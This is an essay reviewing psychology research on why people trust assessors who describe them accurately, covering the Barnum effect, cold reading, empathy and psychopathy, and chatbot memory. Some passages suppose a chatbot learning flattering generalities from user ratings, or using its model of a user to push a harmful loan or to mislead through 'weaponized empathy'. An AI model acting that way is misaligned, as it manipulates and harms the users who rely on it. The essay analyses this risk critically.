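Among people, the likelihood ratio for accuracy may be well above 1. Suppose half of the woman's close friends have guessed that she is afraid of losing her flat, but only one in a hundred of her other acquaintances has. Learning that someone knows about the fear then multiplies the odds that they are a close friend by 50. These numbers are invented too, but they show why it can be sensible to treat a person's knowledge of you as a sign of friendship.

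One reason for such a high ratio is that human attention is scarce. Ohtsubo and colleagues argue that giving more attention to one person leaves less for others, so people will tend to give it to those they value. Attention would then be a fairly credible sign of how much someone values a relationship, even though a moment of it takes little effort.

Japanese students answered 20 trivia questions on a laptop in an experiment testing whether people respond to attention itself, and not just to the help that often comes with it. Each student believed they had a partner, who was in fact a computer program. A signal on the screen turned blue to show that the partner had chosen to look at the student's current question. The partner could not help. Afterwards, the students rated on a seven-point scale how well the partner would understand and accept them, and how much the partner had cared. The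 average was 4.58 when the signal was blue for about 16 of the 20 questions and 2.82 when it never turned blue.

Some of this gap may have come from annoyance with partners who never looked. In the next experiment, the signal turned blue equally often for everyone, but the researchers told some students that the computer decided when their partner would see their question. These students' average rating was 3.63, close to the middle of the scale, compared with 4.67 among those who thought their partner had chosen to look.

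A chatbot's memory is more like the attention that nobody chose. When the feature is on, the software records notes on whoever is typing, and keeping notes on the woman doesn't reduce its attention to anyone else. By the students' standard, she should feel roughly neutral about it. Yet the students who felt that a partner cared about them were responding to a coloured signal from a computer program, so people clearly can feel that software cares about them when they mistake it for a person who has chosen to pay attention.

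Companies do spend money on building these features, which is evidence that they expect to gain from knowing their users. It is weaker evidence that they want what is good for those users. Similarly, a salesperson may pay close attention to a customer because they value the relationship, without necessarily wanting what is good for the customer. Ohtsubo and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether attentive partners are more committed. Their experiments establish how people react to attention, not whether that reaction is correct.

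A later experiment used accuracy itself as the sign of attention. In *Social Attention Promotes Partner Intimacy*, Ohtsubo and Tamada (2016) asked 48 students to write a self-introduction containing 15 facts, such as a hobby and a favourite sport. Another 12 students each read several of these essays and had 90 seconds for each. The researchers told half of the readers to pay close attention to the content and the other half to circle certain letters. The readers then wrote down all the facts they could remember. The attentive readers got about 14 right, compared with about 5 for those who circled letters.

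The writers marked these answers without knowing what instructions their reader had received. Those with an accurate reader felt closer to them (5.15 against 4.07 out of 7) and rated them as nicer and more helpful (4.90 against 3.77). But the readers' accuracy came from the researchers' instructions, and a reader told to pay attention was no more likely to be kind than one told to circle letters. Accuracy was therefore almost no evidence of kindness (a likelihood ratio of about 1), yet the writers treated it as evidence. Their mistake was understandable, because people in ordinary life mostly choose whom to pay attention to, and the writers had no way of knowing that these readers hadn't chosen.

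The 48 writers shared just 12 readers, so the experiment is smaller than it looks. Despite the higher ratings, accuracy made no meaningful difference to how much the writers gave when they divided some money between themselves and their reader.

### Close relationships and good records

The people closest to us tend to know us best. In Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's comparison of personality judgements, the computer needed far more Facebook Likes to beat a spouse than to beat a work colleague. So if you knew only that a person had described you very accurately, you could reasonably guess that they were close to you and that you had already seen how they treat you.

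The computer in that study had no personal relationship with the people it judged, so this reason for trusting an accurate judge applies poorly to AI. If the chatbot's interests never conflicted with the woman's during a year of conversations, she hasn't learned how it behaves when they do.

A chatbot's record of good advice is better evidence about its future advice than its accurate model of the user is. Suppose the company that runs the chatbot earns money only when its users repay their debts, so it has a reason to give the woman sound advice about loans. If the chatbot's advice has been good so far, she can expect it to stay good without deciding whether the chatbot is benevolent. Its advice is also easier to check than a human adviser's, because many people can ask it the same question and compare the answers.

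What a user can infer from an AI's track record depends on whether the incentives stay the same. For example, the product recommendations ChatGPT made before it carried advertisements can be evidence of its competence, but they are poor evidence of how it would handle a conflict between users' interests and an advertiser's.

### Understanding without concern

Psychologists distinguish between cognitive empathy (working out what other people think or feel) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) looked for people who had one without the other. They compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16, including 21 with psychopathic tendencies (serious behaviour problems combined with callousness), 21 autistic boys and 31 boys in a comparison group.

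To measure concern, the researchers asked the boys to imagine being aggressive towards another boy and to rate how much they would care about making him feel bad. To measure understanding, they told a story in which a boy hides chocolate from a girl, who sees him do it through a window. The boys had to work out where he would expect her to look. They also watched cartoons of triangles that seemed to trick one another, and explained what was happening.

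The boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less about their victims than the comparison boys did, but they were not significantly worse at working out what others were thinking. The autistic boys found this harder, but they cared about victims as much as the comparison boys did. Either ability could be weak while the other was reasonably good.

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits were slightly worse at working out what others think and feel, with a correlation of −0.126. This doesn't support the film stereotype of the psychopath who reads minds brilliantly. If you picked two people at random, the one with more psychopathic traits would be worse at this about 54% of the time, assuming both measures follow bell curves. The link was slightly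 stronger for callousness and manipulativeness than for impulsive and antisocial traits.

Song and colleagues also calculated that a typical study in this field had only about a 22% chance of detecting such a small effect. So when Jones and colleagues found no significant difference with 21 boys in a group, there may still have been a small one. Some studies with adults have also found no significant effect. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy*, the correlation between prisoners' psychopathy scores and their skill at reading mental states from photographs of eyes was just 0.09, which was not significantly different from zero.

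The deficit in concern is larger. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies and found a correlation of −0.347 between psychopathy and affective empathy. For Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative approach to other people, the correlation was −0.291 with affective empathy but only −0.089 with cognitive empathy. *Feeling, Caring, Knowing Revisited* (Brazil, Kurganov and colleagues, 2024) separated sharing someone's feelings from caring about them. Among 884 college students, only caring was independently linked to psychopathic traits in an analysis that also included cognitive empathy. The students described themselves, and people may not be good judges of their own empathy.

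Skill with emotions seems to be weak evidence of good character in humans. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, combined 38 studies and found that people with higher emotional intelligence tended to be less Machiavellian (a correlation of −0.29) and less psychopathic (−0.17). At −0.29, the more emotionally intelligent of two random people would be the less Machiavellian one about 59% of the time, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on when deciding whom to trust. Part of the link may come from how emotional intelligence is defined, since many researchers count empathy as a component of it.

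Applying even this modest correlation to AI would be risky. In people, understanding and concern develop in the same families and friendships, and someone who cares about others has more reason to work out what they feel. A language model can learn to predict people from text without any of that history. Researchers disagree about whether an AI that understands human values would come to share them, and correlations found in humans can't settle the question.

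### How accuracy raises the stakes

Skill may mostly help people act on the motives they already have. *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (Côté, DeCelles and colleagues, 2011) includes a study in which participants took points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a person's chance of winning a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum, there would be no lottery. Participants who said that kindness and compassion were central to who they are acted more for the group's benefit, especially if they knew more about how to manage emotions.

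In the other study, Machiavellian people admitted to more bad behaviour at work, such as embarrassing a colleague in public, and the link was again stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Côté compares emotional intelligence to verbal or mathematical skill, which people can use for moral or selfish goals. Nagler, Reiter and colleagues, in *Is there a ‘‘dark intelligence’’?*, similarly found among 594 people that the link between emotional intelligence and manipulating others depended on how narcissistic or psychopathic they were. Having an accurate model of someone is different from managing emotions, but both can make a person more effective at whatever they are trying to do.

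An AI system that knows its user well could give her advice that fits her better if it is benevolent, but it could do her more harm if it isn't. Its accuracy can therefore change whether she should defer to it, even if the chance that it is benevolent stays the same.

Here is another illustration with invented numbers. The woman is 90% sure that the chatbot is benevolent. If it knows little about her, following its advice will bring her a benefit of 10 if she is right and a harm of 50 if she is wrong. The expected value of deferring is the average result, weighted by probability:

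0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 9 − 5 = 4

After a year, the chatbot knows her much better. The benefit has doubled to 20, but the possible harm has risen to 200:

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = 18 − 20 = −2

She is as confident in the chatbot as before, but deferring to it is no longer worthwhile on average. She used to need to be at least 83% sure it was benevolent for deferring to break even, and now she needs to be about 91% sure.

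The result depends on the harm growing faster than the benefit. If both had doubled, the expected value would have doubled too, from 4 to 8. The harm won't always grow faster, but it could. Even an excellent loan can save the woman only a limited amount of money, while a bad one could make her lose the flat. A chatbot with no information about her could only push a bad loan in general terms, and she might well refuse. One that has information about her fear could offer the loan on a day when she is worried about the rent. After a year of accurate remarks, she may also check its advice less often, which would make her more likely to accept a harmful recommendation.

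Accuracy could affect both sides of the calculation. If it were also mild evidence of goodwill, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, her confidence would rise from 90% to 93%. Deferring would then be worth about 4.8, slightly more than at the start. Whether she should rely more on a system that knows her well depends on which effect is larger, and she can't work that out from its accuracy alone.

People may already demand better evidence when they have more to lose. Ohtsubo and colleagues mention unpublished data in which small gestures, such as emotional support that took little effort, strengthened romantic relationships less than friendships, while expensive gifts strengthened both equally. They suggest this is because a romantic partner's betrayal can do more damage than a friend's.

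The woman can also reduce the possible harm without learning more about the chatbot's motives. Suppose she follows its advice only when she can still undo the decision, and this limits the harm to 50 while keeping the benefit at 20. With the same 90% confidence, deferring is worth 13.

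## The Barnum effect and trust in the assessor

People who read a description of themselves seldom have an outside standard to check it against, so they judge it by how accurate it feels. A description can feel very accurate even if its author knows nothing about the reader, and it can also raise the reader's opinion of the author or of the test behind it. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a demonstration of both effects in a class of students.

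### One sketch for 39 students

Forer told his introductory psychology class about his own test, the Diagnostic Interest Blank, which covers things like hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes. The students asked to take it, so he gave it to 39 of them and promised each a short personality sketch. A week later, each student received a typed page with their name on it. Every page carried the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. He used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart so that nobody could read a neighbour's page.

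After reading the sketch, the students turned it over and rated, from 0 to 5, how effective the test was at revealing personality and how well the sketch revealed their own basic characteristics.

| Rating | Students who gave it to the test | Students who gave it to the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (perfect) | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 25 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only one student rated the test below 4, and only five rated the sketch below 4. The average was about 4.3 for both.

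The students then went back to the sketch and marked each statement true, false or uncertain. Some statements did much better than others:

| Statement, in brief | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs to be liked and admired | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Tends to be self-critical | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a lot of unused ability | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| Has weaknesses but can usually make up for them | 31 | 0 | 8 |
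| Has had sexual difficulties | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Looks disciplined but feels insecure inside | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Sometimes has serious doubts about a decision | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| Likes some variety and dislikes restrictions | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes pride in thinking independently | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| Has learned not to be too frank with others | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| Is sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved | 34 | 1 | 4 |
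| Has some unrealistic hopes | 12 | 9 | 18 |
| Has security as a major goal | 28 | 7 | 4 |

Forer reports that the average student accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. Only two students accepted all of them, so at least 11 of the 13 students who had called the test perfect later doubted or rejected something in the sketch. The harshest critic accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2 but the test a 4.

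Students who accepted more of the statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but their ratings of the test had no significant relationship with the number they accepted. Forer concluded that a certain minimum of correct statements was enough for students to fully approve of the test. His data can't rule out a weak relationship, because there were only 39 students and all but one rated the test a 4 or a 5. But the data do show that several wrong statements weren't enough to turn anyone against the test.

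He then asked the students to raise their hands if the test had done a good job, and nearly all did. When he read the first statement aloud and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing. At least a third of the students asked for copies to try on their friends.

Three weeks later, Forer pretended to have lost track of who had given which rating, and asked the 32 students present to write theirs down from memory. Eight remembered rating the sketch lower than they had, and none remembered rating it higher. He thought they were protecting their self-esteem. Their remembered ratings of the test showed no such shift.

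### Confirming a prediction and trusting its author

Forer was mainly worried about his own profession. Psychologists sometimes checked a test by asking clients whether the results were right, a practice he called personal validation. He saw a "great danger" in uncritically treating a confirmed prediction as evidence for the test, theory or person that produced it.

His reason was that contradictory theories can lead to the same prediction. An astrologer and a psychologist might both tell a client that she is self-critical. If she agrees, she confirms what both said but learns nothing about whether astrology works. To earn her trust, an assessor would have to say different things about different clients and be right about each.

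A handwriting analyst in a nightclub offered Forer a reading and told him the method was scientific because clients agreed with their readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded.

Suppose someone writes 13 statements that are each true of 90% of people, and that whether one statement fits a person has no bearing on whether the others do. The share of people who fit all 13 is 0.9 multiplied by itself 13 times:

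0.9¹³ ≈ 0.254

In a group of 1,000 people, the sketch would be completely right about 254, wrong on one statement about 367, and wrong on two about 245. So 866 people would get at least 11 correct statements out of 13 from someone who had never met them. Real statements tend to overlap (people who are self-critical may also feel insecure), which would usually raise the number of perfect fits above 254.

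The students' statements were less universal than this. If accepting each statement were independent of accepting the others, about 2% of people would accept all 13, or fewer than one student in a class of 39. Two students accepted all 13, and the sketch impressed the others even though they didn't accept every statement.

One correct specific statement can be stronger evidence that an assessor knows a client than 13 correct general ones. Suppose a client thinks it equally likely that the assessor knows her well and will get everything right, or that he gives everyone the same 13 statements, which would all be true of her with probability 0.254. If all 13 turn out to be true, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.254, or about 3.9, and her confidence that he knows her should rise from 50% to 80%. A single correct statement that applies to only one person in 50 would have a likelihood ratio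 of 50 and should raise her confidence from 50% to 98%.

To make this calculation, though, she has to know how common each characteristic is. Forer thought people lacked this knowledge because they recognise a trait in themselves without noticing it in everyone else. The woman whose chatbot guessed that she was afraid of losing her flat has the same difficulty. The guess seemed remarkable to her because she had told nobody about the fear. But she had just asked for help with a household budget, and if one in four people who do that are afraid of losing their homes, the ratio is at most 4. The chatbot's other remark, that she asks about money on days when she complains about her manager, is much harder to get right by luck.

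### Are people wrong to agree?

The effect is named after the showman P. T. Barnum, but psychologists disagree about why. In their research review, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) trace the name to his rule of having a little something for everybody. Rutledge (1995), in *Students' sophistication level and confidence in testing procedures predicts susceptibility to the Barnum effect*, traces it to the saying that there's a sucker born every minute. People in these experiments may simply be agreeing with statements that have something in them for everyone, as the first explanation implies, or they may be gullible, as the second implies.

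Dickson and Kelly object to calling people gullible for accepting Barnum descriptions. Most people are sometimes critical of themselves, so a student who marks that statement true is answering correctly. The same student would be unlikely to agree with a statement that is true of few people, such as having one brown eye and one grey eye. On this view, participants in the experiments were mostly answering honestly about themselves.

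This is a good defence of the students' answers about the statements, but not of their ratings of the test. A student who correctly says she is self-critical can still be wrong to conclude that the Diagnostic Interest Blank detected it.

People can also tell when a description would fit others just as well, at least if someone asks. Dickson and Kelly report that Greene (1977) asked students whether a general sketch was accurate and, separately, whether it described them as unique people. The students said it was accurate but could apply equally well to their classmates. In a later experiment (Harris and Greene, 1984), students rated a general sketch as less individual than feedback from a real personality test, but also as more accurate. Someone who went by felt accuracy alone would therefore have preferred the general sketch, even though it contained no information about them.

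Rutledge got a different result with 35 students at the University of Alaska. Those who rated their sketch as more accurate also tended to rate it as more unique (a correlation of 0.76). But the question about uniqueness began with a statement that someone had tried to make the sketch fit them as a unique individual, which probably encouraged them to say that it did. The correlation is also compatible with Greene's finding, since students could all rate their sketch lower for uniqueness than for accuracy, while those who gave higher ratings for one still gave higher ratings for the other.

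Outside an experiment, people may not be asked whether a description is unique to them as well as accurate. Dickson and Kelly think it is unclear whether people make this distinction on their own. They suspect not, because people so often treat an accurate description as proof that the method works.

Giving people false descriptions is a tougher test of gullibility. Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, had Lithuanian students complete a 240-item personality questionnaire. Two or three weeks later, 243 of them received one of four profiles at random: their real one, a general one, a flattering one, or one that reversed their results. For example, a student who scored above average for extraversion might read that they were low in it. The students rated their profiles from 1 (entirely inaccurate) to 7 (entirely accurate).

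The median rating out of 7 was 6 for the real, general and flattering profiles, and 5 for the reversed ones, which is high for descriptions designed to be wrong. Students still tended to rate real profiles higher than reversed ones. If you picked one student from each of these two groups at random, the one with the real profile would have given the higher rating about 75% of the time (counting ties as half).

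Working adults seem to have been harder to fool. In *Gullibility and psychometrics*, Hunt and Biggs (2011) gave 26 employees feedback on 16 personality factors and reversed the high and low scores for some of them. The employees agreed significantly less with the reversed descriptions for 15 of the 16 factors. Hunt and Biggs conclude that employees are unlikely to accept false feedback. However, they report only test statistics, not average ratings, so the employees may have disagreed outright or just been less sure.

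The reversed profiles in the two studies differed in how wrong they were. Hunt and Biggs left middling scores alone and reversed only the clearly high or low ones, whereas Poškus also reversed scores close to average, where the opposite description is only slightly off. The employees also judged one factor at a time. Forer had suggested that people make more mistakes when they judge a sketch as a whole than when they judge it statement by statement.

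Poškus offers a way to reconcile the two views of the people in these experiments by treating a person's overall rating as partly rational. Among students who received the flattering profile, those who really were more conscientious agreed more with the statement that they were conscientious (a correlation of 0.57). Results were similar for extraversion and emotional stability, but weaker for agreeableness and openness. So people do check individual statements against what they know about themselves. Poškus uses "Barnum effect" only for the acceptance of the whole profile that these individual judgements can't explain.

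### What makes a description more convincing

Telling people that a description is about them makes it seem more accurate. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson in which everyone got the same general personality sketch. Some participants were told that it was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people, and the first group rated it as more accurate. Several later experiments found the same. Two found no significant difference, though their results were mostly in the same direction.

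Whenever a chatbot with a memory feature describes its user, the description benefits from this label. The label may also be true, if the chatbot has drawn on that person's conversations, but the experiments show only that the label works when it is false.

People also accept favourable descriptions of themselves more readily than unfavourable ones. Dickson and Kelly report this result in all but one of the experiments that compared the two. That experiment relied on judges' readings of participants' comments instead of participants' own ratings, and two later experiments that used ratings found the usual preference. The people who objected when Bing's early memory feature called them narcissistic were reacting as these participants did.

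Vanity may not be the whole explanation. Changing "you are well liked" to "you are disliked" makes a statement less pleasant but also true of fewer people. Rutledge reports that Snyder and Shenkel (1976) found no significant effect of favourability once they allowed for how often the statements were true. In Rutledge's own experiment, an especially flattering version of the 1949 sketch did no better than the standard one. In Poškus's study, the flattering profile did not receive a higher median rating than the real or general profile. An insulting description probably does worse than a neutral one, but there is less evidence that extra flattery helps.

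The assessor's status usually makes little difference to how people rate a personality sketch of themselves. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment by Ulrich and colleagues (1963) in which students tested their friends and gave them a ready-made sketch. The friends knew the students were beginners, yet 75% of them rated the sketch as good or excellent. Their average rating was 4.05 out of 5, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment with a professional psychologist.

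Unfavourable feedback is an exception. Halperin and colleagues (1976), whose experiment Rutledge summarises, found that people accepted negative descriptions about as readily as positive ones from a high-status assessor, but less readily than positive ones from a low-status assessor. People may therefore believe unpleasant things about themselves, true or false, if they come from a source they already treat as an authority.

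It also seems to matter little whether the description comes from a person or a computer. In Snyder and Larson's experiment, students rated computer printouts as very slightly more accurate than handwritten profiles, but the difference wasn't significant. Baillargeon and Danis (1984) expected the prestige of computers to help people accept unfavourable feedback, but Dickson and Kelly report that it did not.

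By the 1990s, computers had less prestige, at least among Rutledge's students. Before the experiment, they rated their confidence in personality interpretations by a clinical psychologist at 7.2 out of 10, by a clinician with a master's degree at 5.5, and by a computer at 4.9. Each student then received a sketch that supposedly came from one of the three. The source made no significant difference to how accurate or unique the students found the sketch. With only about a dozen students for each source, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but its result fits the earlier ones. People may start out sceptical of a machine and still accept its description of them.

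A description also doesn't need a long examination behind it to seem accurate. In an experiment by Merrens and Richards (1973), which Dickson and Kelly also review, people completed a short, medium or long questionnaire. The short one received the highest ratings for efficiency, accuracy and depth.

### From the description to the assessor

The 1949 experiment measured students' opinions of the test only after they had read their sketches, so it can't show how much those opinions had changed. Snyder, Larsen and Bloom (1976), in *Acceptance of general personality interpretations prior to and after receipt of diagnostic feedback*, asked people both before and after. They told participants that a general sketch was based on a psychological test, their handwriting or their horoscope. Participants found the sketch equally convincing in all three cases, and in each case their faith in the method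 and their opinion of the diagnostician's skill rose significantly after they read it.

Snyder and colleagues describe the participants' reaction as a halo response. After reading the sketch, people tended to think well of both the method and the diagnostician's skills, or badly of both. A description that someone finds wrong could therefore also lower their opinion of the assessor.

Dickson and Kelly list four more studies in which people gained more faith in the test and its interpreter. But in an experiment with 64 undergraduates who took a personality test or had an interview before receiving feedback, faith in the assessment and in the examiner's skill did not increase significantly afterwards. A Lithuanian thesis, *Barnumo efekto sąsajos su asmenybės bruožais ir pasitikėjimu psichologiniu testavimu*, apparently analyses the same 243 students as Poškus and concludes only that the effect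 may slightly improve confidence in psychological testing.

Confidence may also work in the other direction, making a description seem more accurate. Rutledge divided students by how much confidence they had expressed in advance. The more confident half rated their sketches 86% accurate on average, and the less confident half 72%. The Lithuanian thesis found no such link, and Rutledge quotes an earlier correlation of only 0.12 from Snyder and colleagues, compared with 0.38 in his own study. If both effects are real, trust could make the next description feel more accurate, which could then increase trust.

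Gao and Qi (2025), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of the Barnum Effect in Personality Tests*, found a much stronger connection. They gave 79 Chinese university students the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, then showed all of them the same description as their result. The average accuracy rating was 7.46 out of 10, and students who believed more strongly in personality tests gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.78). Gao and Qi interpret this to mean that existing belief makes people more susceptible. But the students rated their belief after reading the description, so the description may have strengthened their belief instead.

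*Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (Gonthier and Thomassin, 2024) reports the largest recent replication, a teaching exercise in which 2,269 psychology students took a brief fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. Afterwards, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it when they became psychologists. This second group was prepared to rely on the test to assess other people, as well as to believe its description of themselves. The percentages don't show how much of this came from the description and how much from other factors, such as the test's professional appearance. Being willing to use a test is also easier than using it on a patient.

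Dickson and Kelly suggest further research into whether one or two stunningly accurate statements lead people to accept everything else in a description. If so, this would explain how a chatbot could earn a lot of trust from two remarks during a conversation about a budget.

Assessors can come to trust their own methods for the same reason. Forer warned that a client's agreement can give a therapist a "false sense of security". Dickson and Kelly add that clients may praise vague, general interpretations more than accurate, specific ones, which encourages clinicians to produce the vague ones. Similarly, if developers rewarded a chatbot for descriptions that users rated highly, it might learn to write agreeable generalities, and the high ratings would make its model of each user look better than it was.

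A description may change how people see themselves before they check it against their own memory, which would weaken an otherwise sensible precaution. Delaney and Woodyard (1974), whose experiment Dickson and Kelly report, gave people astrological profiles that described them as either high or low in dominance and in their liking for change. When the participants then answered questions from a personality test, those with the "high" profiles rated themselves higher on these qualities than those with the "low" profiles did. It isn't clear whether they also behaved differently, or how long the change lasted.

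### Skill and goodwill

Participants in nearly all of these experiments were asked whether a description was accurate, a test worked or an assessor was skilled. These are questions about ability in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust. Participants were seldom asked whether the assessor wanted what was good for them.

Participants also had little reason to wonder whether the assessor meant them well. The assessor was typically a teacher or researcher with nothing to sell, and after rating the sketch, participants had no decisions to make based on the assessor's advice. The 39 students in 1949 could think the Diagnostic Interest Blank was an excellent test without forming a view on whether its inventor cared about them. Their high ratings are good evidence that people overestimate a source's competence, but the ratings would be the same whether or not the students also thought the source was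 kind.

An experiment on liking comes slightly closer. In *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations* (Hewitt, 1969), 12 male students chose words from a list to describe their good and bad characteristics. Four people secretly working with the experimenter then evaluated each student, two favourably and two unfavourably. One evaluation of each kind drew on what the student had said about himself. The students liked the accurate evaluators more than the inaccurate ones, and the favourable evaluators more than the unfavourable ones.

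Liking someone is different from believing that they wish you well, and 12 students is a very small sample. The accurate evaluators also needed no insight, since they only repeated the students' own words back to them.

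## Cold reading and invented AI predictions

The people in the Barnum experiments each read a fixed text. In cold reading, a fortune-teller can adjust what they say while talking to a client, and so sound specific after starting with almost no information. The Psi Encyclopedia traces the name to fortune-tellers' slang for a customer they have never met, who walks in "cold".

### How a cold reading works

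In *Cold Reading*, the psychologist Ray Hyman (1977) explains the method partly from his experience of reading palms for money as a teenager. A reader starts from what is likely to be true of anyone. People go through much the same stages of life, and most who visit a reader are worried about love, money or health, so the reader opens with a general remark about one of these.

The reader then narrows down what sort of person the client is from their clothes, hands and speech, and uses their reaction to each remark to decide whether to continue or change direction. Many of the remarks are really questions, a technique Hyman calls "fishing". Clients tend to answer and add something, and the reader later repeats what they said as if it were an insight.

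Imagine the woman from the earlier sections had gone to a palm reader instead of a chatbot. The reader says he senses some worry about security, and she nods. He asks whether it is about money, or perhaps her home. She says her rent has just gone up. Ten minutes later, he tells her that she is afraid of losing her flat.

Hyman's most important advice is to make the client do the interpreting. The reader explains beforehand that words are imprecise and that the client should translate each statement into the terms of their own life. The reader can then blame any statement that doesn't fit on the client not trying hard enough. When a statement does fit, the client will remember the specific event they thought of and credit the reader with having mentioned it. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client did about 75% of the talking. Afterwards she insisted that she had not said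 a word, and praised the reader for knowing so much.

A good cold reader may also learn a great deal about a client. Hyman retells a magician's story from the 1930s about a young woman who wore a wedding ring, expensive jewellery, a cheap black dress and shoes for people with foot trouble. The reader guessed that her husband had recently died and left her without money, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He concluded that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about accepting so soon. He was right, and he told her that she could marry without further delay, which was what she had come to hear. He had a fairly accurate model of her, but he used it to choose the most welcome answer, which may or may not have been good advice.

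Hyman also says that once clients believe a reader knows one thing he couldn't have learned by normal means, they assume he knows everything and begin to confide in him. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, not an experimental result. He also repeats Freud's story about a woman whose fortune-teller had wrongly predicted that she would have twins. She never had children, but years later she still spoke glowingly of the fortune-teller. Freud attributed this to how badly she had wanted children at the time.

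### Chatbots as accidental psychics

Hyman compared a computer program to a cold reader. Joseph Weizenbaum's MIT program "Doctor" imitated a therapist mainly by turning people's sentences back into questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, it asked whether her boyfriend had made her come here. Hyman writes that this gave users the illusion that the program understood and even sympathised with them, and that many refused to believe there was no human at the other end.

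Baldur Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, revived the comparison for ChatGPT. Developers have people rank a chatbot's replies, then train it to produce more of the kind that rank highly. In a short note in May, Bjarnason argued that answers that feel more accurate will get better ratings, so this training amounts to optimising for the Barnum effect. In July, he expanded the idea into an essay on what he called the "LLMentalist effect" (a mentalist is a stage mind-reader), arguing that the companies had built a mechanical psychic by accident.

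The comparison holds despite the lack of intent. Hyman didn't believe in palmistry when he started, but satisfied clients firmly convinced him that it worked. Then a fellow performer suggested that he tell people the opposite of what their palms indicated, and to his horror, his clients were just as satisfied. He had learned from their approval to give convincing readings, whether or not they were true.

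But Bjarnason argues for this mechanism without measuring it. *A psychic's con* (2025), a blog post about his essay, complains that the essay's title primes readers to be sceptical. Bjarnason was also trying to explain why chatbots seem intelligent, which he thought was an illusion. That claim looks weaker now that chatbots do a lot of work whose quality doesn't depend on how a user feels about it. His mechanism is more plausible for descriptions of the user, because a rating of those may record only whether the user feels accurately described.

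Most steps of a cold reading have a counterpart in a chatbot. For example, in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who used chatbots for fortune-telling, and seven found the readings vague and general. One user supplied the meaning herself, taking a warning about her kidneys to mean that she should go to bed earlier.

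Chatbots also adjust to the client's reactions, and like cold readers they readily drop a wrong guess. They can't see clues such as a wedding ring, but they receive every word the user types. In *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one user describes showing the chatbot DeepSeek another model's objections to its reading. DeepSeek replied that it had overlooked some things and agreed with the other model.

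In Hyman's account, the cold reader has to create an impression of expertise, but chatbot users do this themselves. In a typical prompt, they tell the chatbot that it is a top-tier master of Bazi, a Chinese system that reads a person's fate from the time of their birth.

A chatbot user can check the transcript to see which details they supplied, while the tea-leaf reader's client had to rely on memory. This safeguard is weaker when a chatbot stores notes between conversations, since it may repeat something months after the user has forgotten saying it.

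The comparison fails mainly because a cold reader starts with no information about the particular client, whereas a chatbot may have a year of conversations to draw on. The chatbot is more like the readers Hyman mentions whose assistants search the client's coat and purse in another room. Those readers have real information, although the client may be wrong about how they got it.

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied a chatbot with this kind of information. Twenty people chatted casually with it over several weeks, averaging about 159 messages each. An AI then used the conversations to predict each person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire about their values. It tended to overestimate how much they valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition, but its predictions agreed moderately well with their own answers, which a cold reader's stock phrases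 would not have done.

After a two-hour interview about the results, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. But when they compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the AI's predictions, 15 preferred the first. If the charts had seemed equally good, 15 or more people would have preferred the first only about 2% of the time. So the AI had learned something real about these people, but most could still recognise a better description. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system that understands a person's values uses the appearance of understanding to mislead them.

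### A random mood meter

To find out how much credit people give a machine with no real insight, researchers have to build one. Hyman describes a forerunner of such experiments by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. People explained a personal problem and put yes-or-no questions to a counsellor in the next room, whose answers came from a table of random numbers. The typical participant was sure that the counsellor fully understood the problem and was giving helpful advice.

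Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, did something similar with software. They asked people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. A gauge beside the text, the "E-meter", supposedly showed how positive or negative the writing was. In fact, it moved at random whenever someone typed a word of more than four letters, and slowly drifted towards one end.

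The median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people rated it accurate as inaccurate. But there were only 12 participants, and the researchers changed the system after each of the first four. The meter should also have been right quite often by luck, because one that drifts up or down at random has about an even chance of matching a text that is mostly about bad events.

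The participants' comments on the meter are more informative than their ratings. Several tested it by adding cheerful words or watching how it reacted to particular ones. One noticed that it rose at "father" and "trust", and inferred that it associated family and trust with good things. Another excused a poor result by writing, "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as though the meter could detect how they really felt, whatever their words said. One of these thought the text alone deserved a nearly neutral score, but agreed that the week had been hard. These people knew their own moods, yet they still found ways to interpret random readings as correct.

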